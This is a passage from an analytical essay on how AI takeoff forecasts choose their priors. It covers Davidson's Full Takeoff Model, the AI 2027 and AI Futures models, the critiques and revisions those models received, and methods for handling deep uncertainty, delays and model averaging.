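Chan and colleagues assign no probability to their 17-month figure. Li and colleagues put the probability of an explosion at 74%, but this is not directly comparable with Tadepalli's 49%. The 74% is the probability that one condition holds, assuming that AI already does all the research. The 49% includes a further condition on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks.

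## Priors in two large simulation models

The models discussed so far have a handful of inputs. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and the AI Futures Model, successor to the AI 2027 forecasts, have too many for a reader to check the results by hand. Their assumptions about the shape of a growth curve are also easier to miss than a prior listed in a table.

### The Full Takeoff Model of 2023

Davidson's model contains three production functions: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists their inputs as capital, labour, effective computing power, the level of automation and a general productivity factor. The output of one step determines how much capital, computing power and automation are available in the next.

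All three functions have a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Reduced to capital K and cognitive labour C, such a function is

output = (a K^s + (1 − a) C^s)^(1/s)

If s is negative, each input limits what the other can achieve. With K and C both starting at 1, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only to a^(1/s), which is 4 if a = 0.5 and s = −0.5 (own calculation). Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives a similar limit for his full model, in which infinite cognitive labour would multiply world output by only about four if physical capital and technology were held fixed.

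In Davidson's model, the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do, and the computing power left for running AI determines whether there are enough copies to replace the people doing them. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. He counts a task as one AI can "readily" perform only if organisations could profitably adapt their work within a year so that AI could do it.

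Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's economic potential at some point and then start to raise their spending. The share devoted to AI therefore rises along a path that depends on AI's progress. In GATE, a planner instead chooses the best share at every moment, while Erdil draws a single number for it.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the Monte Carlo analysis, which uses 10,000 samples of the parameters. The distributions express Davidson's beliefs. One of the main inputs, the computation needed to train AGI with 2022 algorithms, has a median of about 10^36 operations. An "aggressive" run changes only the distribution of the computation needed to automate all tasks, so any difference in its results comes from that prior. Epoch AI also published an analysis of how much each parameter matters, but calls it superficial.

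The median takeoff in the model's description lasts 3.6 years, measured from AI that could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in producing goods and services to AI that could automate all of them. This median covers only the draws in which AGI arrives before 2100. In another published run, 11% of draws don't reach full automation by 2100. Counting all of these as slow takeoffs would raise the median by about a fifth (own calculation).

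That second run has a median takeoff of 2.9 years, and its results show how much the endpoints matter:

| Start and end of takeoff | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 100% of tasks in goods and services | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
| 20% to 100% of tasks in research | 1.6 years | 4.3 years | 14.6 years |
| Cognitive output multiplied by 2, to multiplied by 10 | 0.7 years | 2.1 years | 8.6 years |
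| World output growing 5% a year, to 20% | 0.7 years | 2.4 years | 12.2 years |

The first row is close to log-normal. A log-normal with the same median and a log standard deviation of 1.07 has a 20th percentile of 1.2 years, an 80th percentile of 7.1 and a mean of 5.1 (own calculations), compared with published figures of 1.2, 7.6 and 5.1. Erdil's takeoff times are also nearly log-normal, but with a log standard deviation of 1.82. So a model with far more inputs can still produce a narrower distribution, although the two models' takeoff intervals are not the same.

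The model's dates have become outdated faster than its structure. With Davidson's settings, its median date for AGI was 2040, but computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. Putting in newer figures moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Model's December 2025 review.

### AI 2027's priors on doubling times

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025, in which AI companies develop superhuman AI in 2027. Its supporting forecasts use one model for the date of a superhuman coder and another for the takeoff that follows. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer and is efficient enough for the company to run 30 copies per research engineer on 5% of its computing power.

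The simpler of the two timeline models extends the trend in METR's time horizon, but uses a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. It starts from a horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025.

| Input | Central value | 80% range | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon needed (Lifland) | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years | Log-normal |
| Horizon needed (Jurkovic) | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years | Log-normal |
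| Doubling time of the horizon | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months | Log-normal |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months | Log-normal |
| Lead of companies' internal models | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months | Log-normal |

The horizons are in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year. Lifland's upper value of 1,200 years is so high because he allows for a large gap between METR's tidy test tasks and the work of a real AI company.

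For the doubling time, Lifland and Jurkovic weighed METR's estimates of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months since 2024, along with 2.5 months on a separate set of programming problems. A log-normal suits a doubling time for the same reasons it suits a growth rate. The 80% range corresponds to a log standard deviation of 0.5, or a factor of 1.65 (own calculation). METR's later estimate of 131 days, or 4.3 months, is near the middle of that range.

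Their second model starts from the date when AI reaches the level of the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to cross several gaps between these tasks and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without ready-made tests. Each gap except the one for time horizons has a log-normal prior. For example, Lifland estimates that learning to work without external feedback would take 6 months at the 2024 pace of progress, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 45 months.

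If one gap turns out harder than expected, the others probably will too. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore draw a set of normal variables with a correlation of 0.7 and use each variable's percentile to pick a value from the corresponding gap's prior. This leaves each prior and the mean of the total unchanged, but for Lifland's six log-normal gaps it raises the total's standard deviation from 100 months to 146 (own calculation). Independent draws would leave out much of this uncertainty, because easy gaps would often offset hard ones.

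### A curve with a built-in end date

The time-horizon model also needs an assumption about whether each doubling takes as long as the last. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which doubling times stay constant, 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to growth in which each takes 10% more. In all three cases, the model then speeds up progress further to account for AI's own contribution to research.

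If the first doubling takes d months, n superexponential doublings take

d (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10 d (1 − 0.9^n)

As n grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the total approaches 10d, so the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the initial doubling time, whatever the starting horizon. This takes 45 months if the initial doubling time is 4.5 months, and 25 to 90 months over the 80% range for d.

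The engineer Peter Johnson and another early critic examined the forecast closely. One objection was that the model's results barely depended on what AI could already do. The next table shows why, assuming a required horizon of ten years and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It leaves out research speed-ups and the smaller adjustments (own calculations).

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
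|---|---|---|---|
| 15 milliseconds | 32 | 12 years | 3.6 years |
| 15 minutes | 16 | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 4 hours | 12 | 4.6 years | 2.7 years |

In the superexponential case, a nearly millionfold difference in an AI's starting ability changes the time it takes to replace the world's best programmers by less than a year. An AI that could only do 15-millisecond tasks would still be on course to replace them within four years.

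The objection's stronger claim was that this case practically fixed the median of the whole forecast, because the superexponential draws are the early ones. This is only partly right. With Lifland's priors, again without research speed-ups, about 70% of the draws below the median are superexponential. The median wait is about four and a half years, compared with three if all growth were superexponential and six if all were exponential. But the superexponential case has a weight of 45%, which is not quite enough to determine the median alone. With a starting value of 15 milliseconds, the median wait rises to about eight years (own calculations).

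Lifland made a similar point in reply, noting that medians in the critic's own chart ranged from 2027 to 2035 for different starting horizons. He conceded that the behaviour at very short horizons was unreasonable. His 45% probability of superexponential growth was tied to the horizon of early 2025, and he would have given a much lower one if AI had started at a very short horizon. He still thought a substantial chance of such growth was justified.

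The critic also suspected double counting. Lifland and Jurkovic had cited the shorter doubling times since 2024 as evidence for a superexponential trend, but if AI was already speeding up research, as the model assumes, that could explain the same data. Lifland answered that the two effects are distinct. That is true in principle, since one is about how hard longer tasks are and the other about how fast research goes, but the same faster trend can't be full evidence for both.

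### What the revision changed

In May 2025 Lifland revised both timeline models and credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all the changes. Superexponential growth now had a 25% chance of applying from the start and a rising chance of starting as horizons lengthened. In the time-horizon model, the median date of a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the 90th percentile from 2039 to 2052. In the model with gaps, the median moved from December 2028 to March 2030.

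The largest change was to the research speed-up. The first version had not properly allowed for diminishing returns to research, and correcting this added 13 months to the time-horizon model's median. The new treatment of superexponential growth added five months, and replacing the fixed 10% shortening with a distribution added one.

A mistake in the code, which could not be found by examining the priors, had also exaggerated the early speed-ups. The model raises the pace of research gradually between today's AI and a superhuman coder. If the pace rises from 1.1 times normal to 8.5 times, the intended value halfway is 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the mistake shifted the median by about nine months.

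Another critic argued that the particular superexponential curve was arbitrary and had almost no support in data. Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that the choice was fairly arbitrary, but found the critic's alternative less plausible. They also defended using judgement where there are no data. They wrote that they would welcome more empirical validation, but that it was not yet feasible for a model that includes all the highly relevant factors. They said the revised models still gave a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Someone certain that the trend was not inherently superexponential would get a much lower figure, though still above 10%.

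That reply supports the claim that an early date was possible, but it doesn't justify the precision of the medians, which had moved by 15 to 18 months within weeks of publication because of changes to the equations.

### Inverse Gaussian or log-normal?

A separate dispute concerned the distribution of doubling times. A critic argued that a log-normal prior gives far too much probability to very fast doublings, and proposed an inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance. With mean m and shape parameter k, its density is

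f(x) = √(k / (2πx³)) × exp(−k (x − m)² / (2m²x))

This distribution describes how long a quantity takes to reach a fixed level if it drifts upwards at a steady average rate with random shocks, so it is a natural choice for the length of a single noisy doubling. The derivation does not cover a forecaster's ignorance of the average rate, which is a different kind of uncertainty.

For the main prior, which has an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, the choice between a log-normal and an inverse Gaussian makes little difference. Lifland plotted the two curves and found them very similar. The log-normal puts 4.2% of its probability below two months, and the inverse Gaussian puts 4.1% there (own calculation).

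The critic then narrowed the objection to a second prior, which the model with gaps uses for the doubling time once AI has mastered RE-Bench. This prior has an 80% range of 0.5 to 18 months. The critic said the ratio m/k should be far below 2/ln 2, or about 2.9, for the inverse Gaussian to describe a doubling process sensibly. The ratio is 0.28 for the main prior but 6.1 for this one.

| Prior with a mean of 8.0 months | Below 3 days | Below 1 month | Median |
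|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 0.7% | 22% | 3.0 months |
| Inverse Gaussian | 0.03% | 29% | 2.1 months |

The table (own calculations) supports the original complaint for doublings of a few days. But the inverse Gaussian has a lower median and gives more probability to doublings of less than a month, so swapping the distributions would not obviously lengthen the forecast.

The better part of the criticism is about the width of the second prior. Its 10th percentile is five times as fast as the main prior's and its median is somewhat faster, but its mean is slower. Lifland and Jurkovic widened it to allow for a change of trend and a different mix of tasks. In a log-normal prior, this added uncertainty also makes extremely fast progress more likely. The critic suggests narrowing the distribution while keeping its mean, which would raise the median and delay the predicted arrival of the superhuman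 coder.

### The AI Futures Model

The successor appeared in December 2025 and covers both the timeline and the takeoff. It has three stages:

1. AI advances until it can replace a company's whole coding staff, a milestone called the Automated Coder.
2. AI improves at "research taste", meaning the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from them, until it matches the best human researcher.
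3. AI carries on the research without people, up to artificial superintelligence (ASI). An ASI exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

The first stage still relies on METR's trend, but the horizon now depends on effective computing power rather than directly on the date. If growth in computing power or research staff slows, the horizon grows more slowly too. Research also needs computing power for experiments, a requirement the AI 2027 timeline models left out.

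With Lifland's parameters, the median date for the Automated Coder is late 2030 and the 90th percentile is 2062. He moved these to mid-2032 and 2085 in his overall forecast, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because it does not represent shortages of training data. He thought his instinct to add time to the AI 2027 models for similar reasons had turned out well.

Takeoff here means the period from the Automated Coder to ASI. In Lifland's simulations, it takes less than a year in 26% of cases and less than three years in 43%, so the median is above three years. His overall forecast raises these probabilities to 30% and 60%, which puts the median below three years. He makes this adjustment by judgement, to account for the automation of chip-making and the wider economy, which the model omits.

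The speed of takeoff depends heavily on whether better research taste can sustain acceleration without more computing power or better coding. The developers summarise this with a ratio b, the time taken for AI's contribution to research speed to double, divided by the time taken for the previous doubling. A b below 1 means acceleration. Davidson and Houlden address the same question in their simulation, but in terms of how efficiently AI can reach a given performance.

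The AI 2027 takeoff model had a b of about 0.7 at its central values. In the new model the median b is 1.2, so each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving. But b is below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. These figures fit a log-normal distribution well, since one with a median of 1.2 and 38% of its probability below 1 has 18% below 0.7 (own calculation). As with λ/β, such a distribution allows successive doublings to get either slower or faster.

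The developers deliberately correlate the parameters for how fast coding improves with those for how fast research taste improves, so simulations with an early superhuman coder also tend to have a fast takeoff. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a value of b below AI 2027's central value, about twice the overall share. Kokotajlo is unsure that this correlation is right. He suggests that if AGI comes late, the vast amount of computing power built up by then could make takeoff extremely fast. Erdil also argues from accumulated computing power that a later takeoff would be faster.

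Other researchers sometimes use a single figure from this work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies competition between AI companies. Like *Agreements Have a Clock*, it assumes 18 months from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. That figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from the median of its simulations. Gan tests periods from 9 to 36 months and finds that the calibration has no solution below about 13 months. In Lifland's simulations, 26% of runs reach ASI, a later milestone, within a year, so the chance of a takeoff that short is at least 26%.

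### Does the horizon have to become infinite?

The new model's central settings still include superexponential growth in the time horizon. The developers argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the time horizon must reach infinity at a finite date, which an exponential never does. They also call the point confusing and say it depends on how one interprets horizon lengths.

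A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog disputes this. The commenter argues that to be superhuman, AI needs only a horizon longer than anything one person could achieve in a lifetime, and that exponential growth would also reach it. The commenter regards exponential growth as the natural default.

*Timelines Forecast* had itself raised the related doubt that METR measures whether AI succeeds at a task, not whether it does better than a person. If AI, like people, succeeds less often on longer tasks, its measured horizon stays finite even if it outperforms everyone. This seems a serious problem for the argument from infinity, but not for the weaker claim that doublings get easier, since going from one-year to two-year projects may well require fewer new skills than going from one-hour to two-hour projects.

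Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues for superexponential growth based on how AI works on software. An AI that can keep noticing and correcting its mistakes can continue for as long as necessary, so beyond some point each doubling should be easier than the last. The post argues that this has already begun on software tasks that are easy to check. On other tasks, it describes AI as limited by poor judgement and by mistakes it struggles to recognise, which is a reason not to extend the same curve to all AI research.

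Kokotajlo leaned against reading the faster trend since 2024 as a sign of superexponential growth. Progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, including ones where nobody expects superexponential growth. He thought a more likely cause was that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, which they could not keep doing at the same pace.

### When the curve outweighs its parameters

Kokotajlo also tested how much the choice of growth curve matters. With his parameters, the Automated Coder arrives in 2029. Switching to exponential growth alone delays it to 2034, but also setting the doubling time to about four months, as in recent data, brings the date back to 2030.

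How far ahead the forecast reaches decides which matters more. In the AI 2027 equations, n doublings take longer under exponential than under superexponential growth by a factor of

n / (10 (1 − 0.9^n))

For four doublings, the curve changes the wait by a factor of only 1.16, much less than the factor of 1.65 by which the doubling time might typically be wrong. The two factors are equal at about 12 doublings. Lifland's central values require 16 doublings, and there the curve changes the wait by a factor of two (own calculations).

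A superexponential and an exponential curve can fit the same early data almost equally well but give forecasts nearly two years apart. After 18 months, the superexponential curve with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months has gone through 4.9 doublings. An exponential with a constant doubling time of 3.7 months reaches the same point. But the superexponential reaches a ten-year horizon 37 months after the starting date, while the exponential takes 60 months (own calculations).

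Superexponential growth, whose curve reaches infinity, also makes the other priors matter less. The required horizon has by far the widest prior in Lifland's table. Going from one end of its 80% range to the other lengthens the wait from 42 months to 104 under exponential growth, but only from 28 to 41 under superexponential growth (own calculations). A sensitivity analysis limited to superexponential draws would show that the required horizon hardly matters, which could wrongly suggest that there is little point in studying it.

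Between the two generations of the model, changes to the equations shifted the forecast more than new parameter estimates did. With median parameters and superexponential growth in both, the forecast date of the superhuman coder became about five years later, moving from January 2027 to December 2031. The developers attribute about one year of this to new parameter estimates and another to slower projected growth in computing power and staff. The remaining three years come from a weaker research speed-up before the superhuman coder and from including computing power for experiments. Both are mostly changes to the equations.

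A modeller can't simply add a prior on the curve to existing priors on the parameters, because the parameters may mean something different under each curve. Kokotajlo doubted that he should have kept the required horizon fixed when he switched to an exponential, since the switch changes how one interprets long horizons. Erdil's r has the same problem, because its value depends on the B used to calibrate it. Each curve therefore needs its own set of priors, and a forecast is easier to check if the modeller reports each curve's result and weight.

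The sign of B in Erdil's equation determines whether growth reaches infinity, so the type of curve is not chosen separately. His narrow normal prior for B looks like an ordinary parameter prior, but it gives almost 100% weight to one kind of curve, compared with Lifland's original 45%.

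## Whether one prior can represent deep uncertainty

A Monte Carlo forecast of AI takeoff needs a model and a prior for each of the model's inputs. One objection is that nobody knows enough to specify either.

This objection draws on the economist Frank Knight's distinction, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), between "risk," which people can measure, and "uncertainty," which they can't. In a passage that Burgin quotes, Knight wrote that with a risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of cases, either by calculation or from past records. Takeoff isn't a risk in this sense because there are no past cases.

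Policy analysts later broadened the idea to include disagreement. In RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, deep uncertainty covers the model, the probabilities for its inputs, and how people value the outcomes. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* lists the prior distribution among the things in dispute. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel go further and hold that nobody can use probabilities to treat uncertainty about a model's structure.

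Applied to takeoff, the argument runs:

1. Nobody knows, and experts do not agree on, the right model of takeoff or the right probabilities for its inputs.
2. A simulation with one model and one set of priors supplies both.
3. Its distribution of takeoff times therefore claims knowledge that nobody has.

The premises are hard to deny, but the conclusion follows only if stating a probability means claiming knowledge. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, say it doesn't. On their view, Erdil's prior for P describes how confident he is in various sizes of the future economy, and he can describe that confidence accurately without knowing anything about the economy of 2070.

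They also argue that weights are unavoidable. Suppose a government can pay now for a safeguard that takes six months to put in place. If it waits until AGI arrives and takeoff lasts less than six months, the safeguard will come too late. Whether the government pays or waits, it acts as if the chance of such a short takeoff were above or below some level, so it may as well state the chance and let others criticise it. A modeller who knows very little can express this uncertainty with a very wide prior.

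### Wide on which scale?

That last step is a problem because a prior can be wide on one scale and narrow on another. Suppose a modeller claims to know only that the rate parameter r is between 0.05, the value for human history, and 50. The modeller could try to express this with a uniform prior, which gives intervals of equal length equal probability. That prior could apply to r, to the logarithm of r, or to the takeoff time, which is 2/r years when B = 0.5 and x(0) = 1. The table shows the results for each choice (own calculations).

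| Quantity given the uniform prior | Median r | Median takeoff time | Chance of more than a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 25 | 29 days | 4% |
| ln r | 1.6 | 15 months | 53% |
| Takeoff time | 0.1 | 20 years | 98% |

All three priors allow the same values but distribute probability over them differently. A uniform prior on r puts 90% of its probability between 5 and 50 because that interval makes up 90% of the range. A uniform prior on log r puts only a third there, because the interval is one of three equal intervals on the logarithmic scale.

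Bayesians have a partial answer for quantities such as r that depend on a unit of time. Someone who knew nothing about the rate should hold the same prior whether the unit is a year or a month. Only a density proportional to 1/r, which is uniform in ln r, has this property. However, this density has infinite total probability over the positive numbers, so the modeller has to add bounds, and these affect the result. Raising the upper bound from 50 to 5,000 cuts the median takeoff time from 15 months to 46 days (own calculation).

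The answer doesn't work for quantities without units, such as the returns to research, λ/β. Suppose three people agree only that the ratio lies between 1/3 and 3. One puts a uniform prior on λ/β, another on its logarithm, and the third on β/λ, the number of doublings of effort needed to double software quality. Without using any evidence about AI, they give 75%, 50% and 25% as the probability that fully automated research accelerates (own calculations).

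So a wide prior doesn't simply represent ignorance. This is less of a problem for priors based on evidence. Erdil centred his prior for r on industry figures, and the likely errors in those figures give some reason to prefer the logarithmic scale. His prior is a judgement that others can dispute, so it would be a mistake to defend it as neutral.

### Using a set of priors

A modeller can use every prior that seems defensible, rather than choosing one, and report the range of results. Robust Bayesian analysts do this to check how much a conclusion depends on a choice that nobody can make precisely. Defenders of imprecise probability make the stronger claim that a reasonable person's belief can itself be a set of probabilities, none of which is the correct one.

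Erdil's prior on P, the size of the economy when AGI arrives, suits this treatment because its median of 90 is far above the 4 to 8 implied by the rest of his essay for Metaculus. Here the median can take any value from 4 to 90, while the width of the prior and the other inputs stay unchanged. The table shows both ends of this range and a value midway between them on a logarithmic scale (own calculations).

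| Median of P | Median takeoff time | Within one month | Within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 months | 6% | 29% |
| 19 | 7 months | 13% | 45% |
| 90 | 3.5 months | 25% | 62% |

Across the set of priors, the median takeoff time ranges from 3.5 to 16 months. The modeller has not weighted the priors, so the set gives no reason to think values near the middle of that range are more likely. Some conclusions hold under every prior, such as that takeoff is more likely than not to take less than two years, but whether it is more likely than not to take less than six months depends on the prior.

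A Bayesian could replace the set with a single prior by having the modeller put a prior on the median itself. This is consistent, but it hides the disagreement among the priors in the set. If the median is uniform between 4 and 90 on a logarithmic scale, the resulting prior on P has a median of 19 and a log standard deviation of 2.66 instead of 2.5 (own calculation). A reader who sees only a median takeoff time of seven months and a slightly wider distribution cannot tell that this median would more than double, or halve, under other priors the modeller found reasonable.

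The set of priors settles some decisions but not others. Suppose a takeoff of less than six months would do ten times as much damage without the safeguard as the safeguard costs. Paying for the safeguard early is then worthwhile if the chance of such a takeoff is above 10%, which it is under every prior in the set. If the damage were only 1.25 times the cost, the chance would have to be above 80%, and it is lower than that under every prior. But if the damage is twice the cost, the threshold is 50%, and the chance is above it under some priors and below it under others. The government then needs a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case in the set. Bayesians reply that some single probability would justify whatever choice the rule leads to. That is true, but it doesn't show that the government believed that probability, and a different rule would have led to a different choice.

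Someone also has to decide which priors belong in the set. Adding a prior centred on the Metaculus forecasters' median for P, 1.7, raises the upper end to about two years. If the median of r can also vary from 1.1 to 25, as in the calibrations on recent investment figures, the median takeoff time ranges from 13 days to 3.6 years, even with the original limits on P (own calculations). Including every defensible prior may be an honest way to represent the uncertainty, but the resulting range is too wide to be very informative.

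New evidence also narrows very large sets of priors slowly or not at all. Suppose each prior on r has a factor of error of 3, and a new, independent measurement has the same factor of error. Every median moves halfway towards the measurement on the logarithmic scale, so a 23-fold range of medians shrinks to a fivefold one (own calculation). But if the medians cover every positive number before the measurement, they still do afterwards, however precise the measurement is.

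### Choosing plans that survive many futures

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, proposes asking which actions today are consistent with people's long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. Analysts examine a vast range of plausible futures and look for near-term strategies that do reasonably well across them, often ones that people can adapt as they learn more. The book uses sustainable development as its example. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, gives a practical reason for this change in approach, arguing that methods built on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when uncertainty is deep.

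Erdil's formula can be used in this way. With B = 0.5, takeoff lasts less than six months whenever

r √x(0) > 4

If r is 3 and the share devoted to AI is 6.7%, this happens once P is above about 27 (own calculation). An analyst can find this boundary without any prior, and it marks the point beyond which waiting for AGI would leave the safeguard too late. The government could then track investment and economic growth, and start building the safeguard as the boundary gets closer.

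This method still requires some weighting. Starting early costs money, so the government has to judge whether the dangerous region is likely enough to matter. Choosing which futures count as plausible is also a rough judgement of probability, since the ones left out get no weight. The method's main advantage is that people who disagree about the priors can still agree on the boundary, provided they accept the formula.

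### What happens when each step takes time

The formula treats improvement as continuous, so that each gain in output speeds up research immediately. But someone has to design, train and test a better system before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and he works out how fast it has to shrink for growth to blow up.

Suppose the nth trip takes a time Tₙ and adds an amount ΔAₙ to AI's ability, A. Ability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

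- the sum of all the Tₙ is finite, and
- the sum of all the ΔAₙ is infinite.

Each trip adds a finite amount, so it takes infinitely many trips to get past every level. They fit into a finite period only if the generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on shrink too slowly, and Ord shows that even enormous gains per trip cannot make up for this. If the nth generation time is 1/n^1.01, the sum is finite, and even shrinking gains of 1/n per trip are enough for a blow-up.

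Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years.

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops in AI development range from decades for a new way of making chips, through months for training a large model, to seconds for adjusting the software around a model. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, because they affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research. If the generation time reaches a minimum and each trip around the loop still improves AI by the same proportion, growth becomes a very fast exponential, then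 levels off as AI approaches some upper limit.

A minimum generation time need not delay large improvements by much. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month, computers after four years are 64 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. They become a thousand times as fast after 51.5 months, compared with 48 without the minimum (own calculations). Ord warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without a singularity. At ten times its current speed, it would compress a decade of progress into each year.

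Li and colleagues obtain a similar result with a different equation. In their model, a software improvement raises research effort only after a fixed deployment delay D:

dA/dt = c A(t)^(1−β) (k A(t−D))^λ

Here A is software quality, and c and k are constants. If y stands for A^β, the equation becomes

dy/dt = C y(t−D)^(λ/β)

where C is another constant. The right-hand side depends only on what y was a time D ago. During the first interval of length D, those past values are already known and finite, so y can only grow by a finite amount. The same is then true of the second interval, and of every later one. Output therefore never becomes infinite at a finite date, however large λ/β is and however short the delay. Li and colleagues also prove this for a version with randomly timed ideas. They note that the proof doesn't cover systems with a second feedback that acts instantly.

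Growth in the delayed model is still faster than exponential when λ/β is above 1. In the long run, the logarithm of software quality is multiplied by λ/β over each period equal to the delay, D. If λ/β is 1.386 and the delay is three months, the logarithm eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

The delay matters much more here than the minimum did in Solomonoff's example, because three months is long compared with the rest of the process. With Li and colleagues' other settings, the model without a delay diverges after 16.7 months. With a three-month delay, software is only about ten times better by then, and it takes about 33 months instead of 15.5 to become a thousand times better (own calculations).

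### Why wider priors do not help

In Erdil's model, widening the priors to allow for such omissions makes the problem worse. Doubling the factor of error on r from 3 to 6 raises the chance of a takeoff in less than a day from 0.8% to 2.4% (own calculation). Such a takeoff is impossible if building a new system takes at least a month.

Widening the prior on B doesn't help either, because no prior on B can give the delayed model's behaviour any probability. The delayed model grows faster than exponentially but never blows up, while in Erdil's equation every B that makes growth faster than exponential also makes it blow up.

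Erdil's equation also has no parameter for delays caused by steps that must be done in sequence. The commenter's objection about adding processors was based on Amdahl's law, which says that such steps limit how much extra processors can help. In his reply to this criticism of the Metaculus essay, Erdil also said that researchers can get around these limits to a substantial extent by changing a system's design. For example, they moved from recurrent networks, which process text in sequence, to transformers, which do far more of the work in parallel. This is a good reason to expect delays to shrink, but it doesn't show that they shrink to zero.

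The modeller therefore has to add the missing parameter, the delay D. A log-normal prior would suit D, which is positive and uncertain by a multiplicative factor. But takeoff time would then need a new definition, such as the time until output has grown a thousandfold, because under the current definition it is infinite in every draw with a positive delay.

### Averaging over models

If nobody knows which equation is right, a modeller can run several and weight their results:

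P(event) = w₁ P₁(event) + w₂ P₂(event) + …

Here P₁ is the probability of the event under the first model, w₁ is the weight on that model, and the weights add up to 1. This is an ordinary use of probability, so Walker and colleagues' claim that nobody can treat model structure in this way seems too strong. For example, the two models could be Li and colleagues' equation with and without a delay. A forecaster who gives each a weight of one half, and who trusts the other settings, would put the chance of a thousandfold improvement within two years at 50%, because one equation gives a probability of 0% and the other gives 100%.

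An average can also give positive weight to curves that a single family leaves out. Ord's example is growth at a speed proportional to A log A, which never reaches infinity in finite time. Economists regard even exact exponential growth as a "knife-edge" case, since a continuous prior on the exponent gives it zero probability. Ord replies that this result comes mostly from the assumed form of the equation. If the form is also uncertain, A log A can have a real chance of being right.

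Averaging dates makes less sense than averaging probabilities, because the average can fall on a date for which neither model predicts anything special. The average time to a thousandfold improvement in the two versions is 24 months. By then, software in the version without a delay has been infinite for more than seven months, while software in the delayed version is only about 50 times better than at the start (own calculations).

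The weights also matter a lot when one of the models never blows up. Mixing Erdil's original forecast with such a model raises the median time to blow-up from 3.5 months to 6 if the added model gets 20% of the weight, and to 19 months if it gets 40%. At 50% or more, there is no finite median (own calculations). People who disagree about the priors in one model will probably disagree about these weights too, so averaging doesn't remove the original dispute. Reporting each model's result beside the average at least lets readers apply their own weights.

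Evidence could eventually settle the weights, but it may not arrive soon enough. Ord points out that a blow-up depends on how growth behaves at arbitrarily high levels, so measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule one out. For example, if monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by 10 percentage points each month, it would look explosive but never become infinite.

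Li and colleagues calculate how long it takes to distinguish steady exponential growth from acceleration under ideal conditions. Their observer sees every new idea, knows how often ideas arrived at the start, and knows how much each idea would speed up the next if growth were accelerating. The observer accepts a 5% risk of mistaking either kind of growth for the other. If every idea improves software by 1%, the observer needs 130 ideas. These take about 6.6 months on average when growth is accelerating, which leaves ten months before the blow-up. If every idea doubles software quality, the observer needs only nine ideas, but they take 17.3 months on average and leave less than two months. Real observers know much less and would also have to distinguish models that differ only in whether there is a delay.

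Averaging models leaves out any that nobody has thought of. A modeller can reserve some weight for "none of these", but that option makes no predictions, so someone has to supply its probabilities by judgement. Lifland did something similar when he moved his forecast later than his model's to allow for unknown mistakes. Averaging also can't correct an error that all the models share. An average of ten versions of Erdil's equation with different priors would still rest on the assumption that AI's improvements speed up research without delay.
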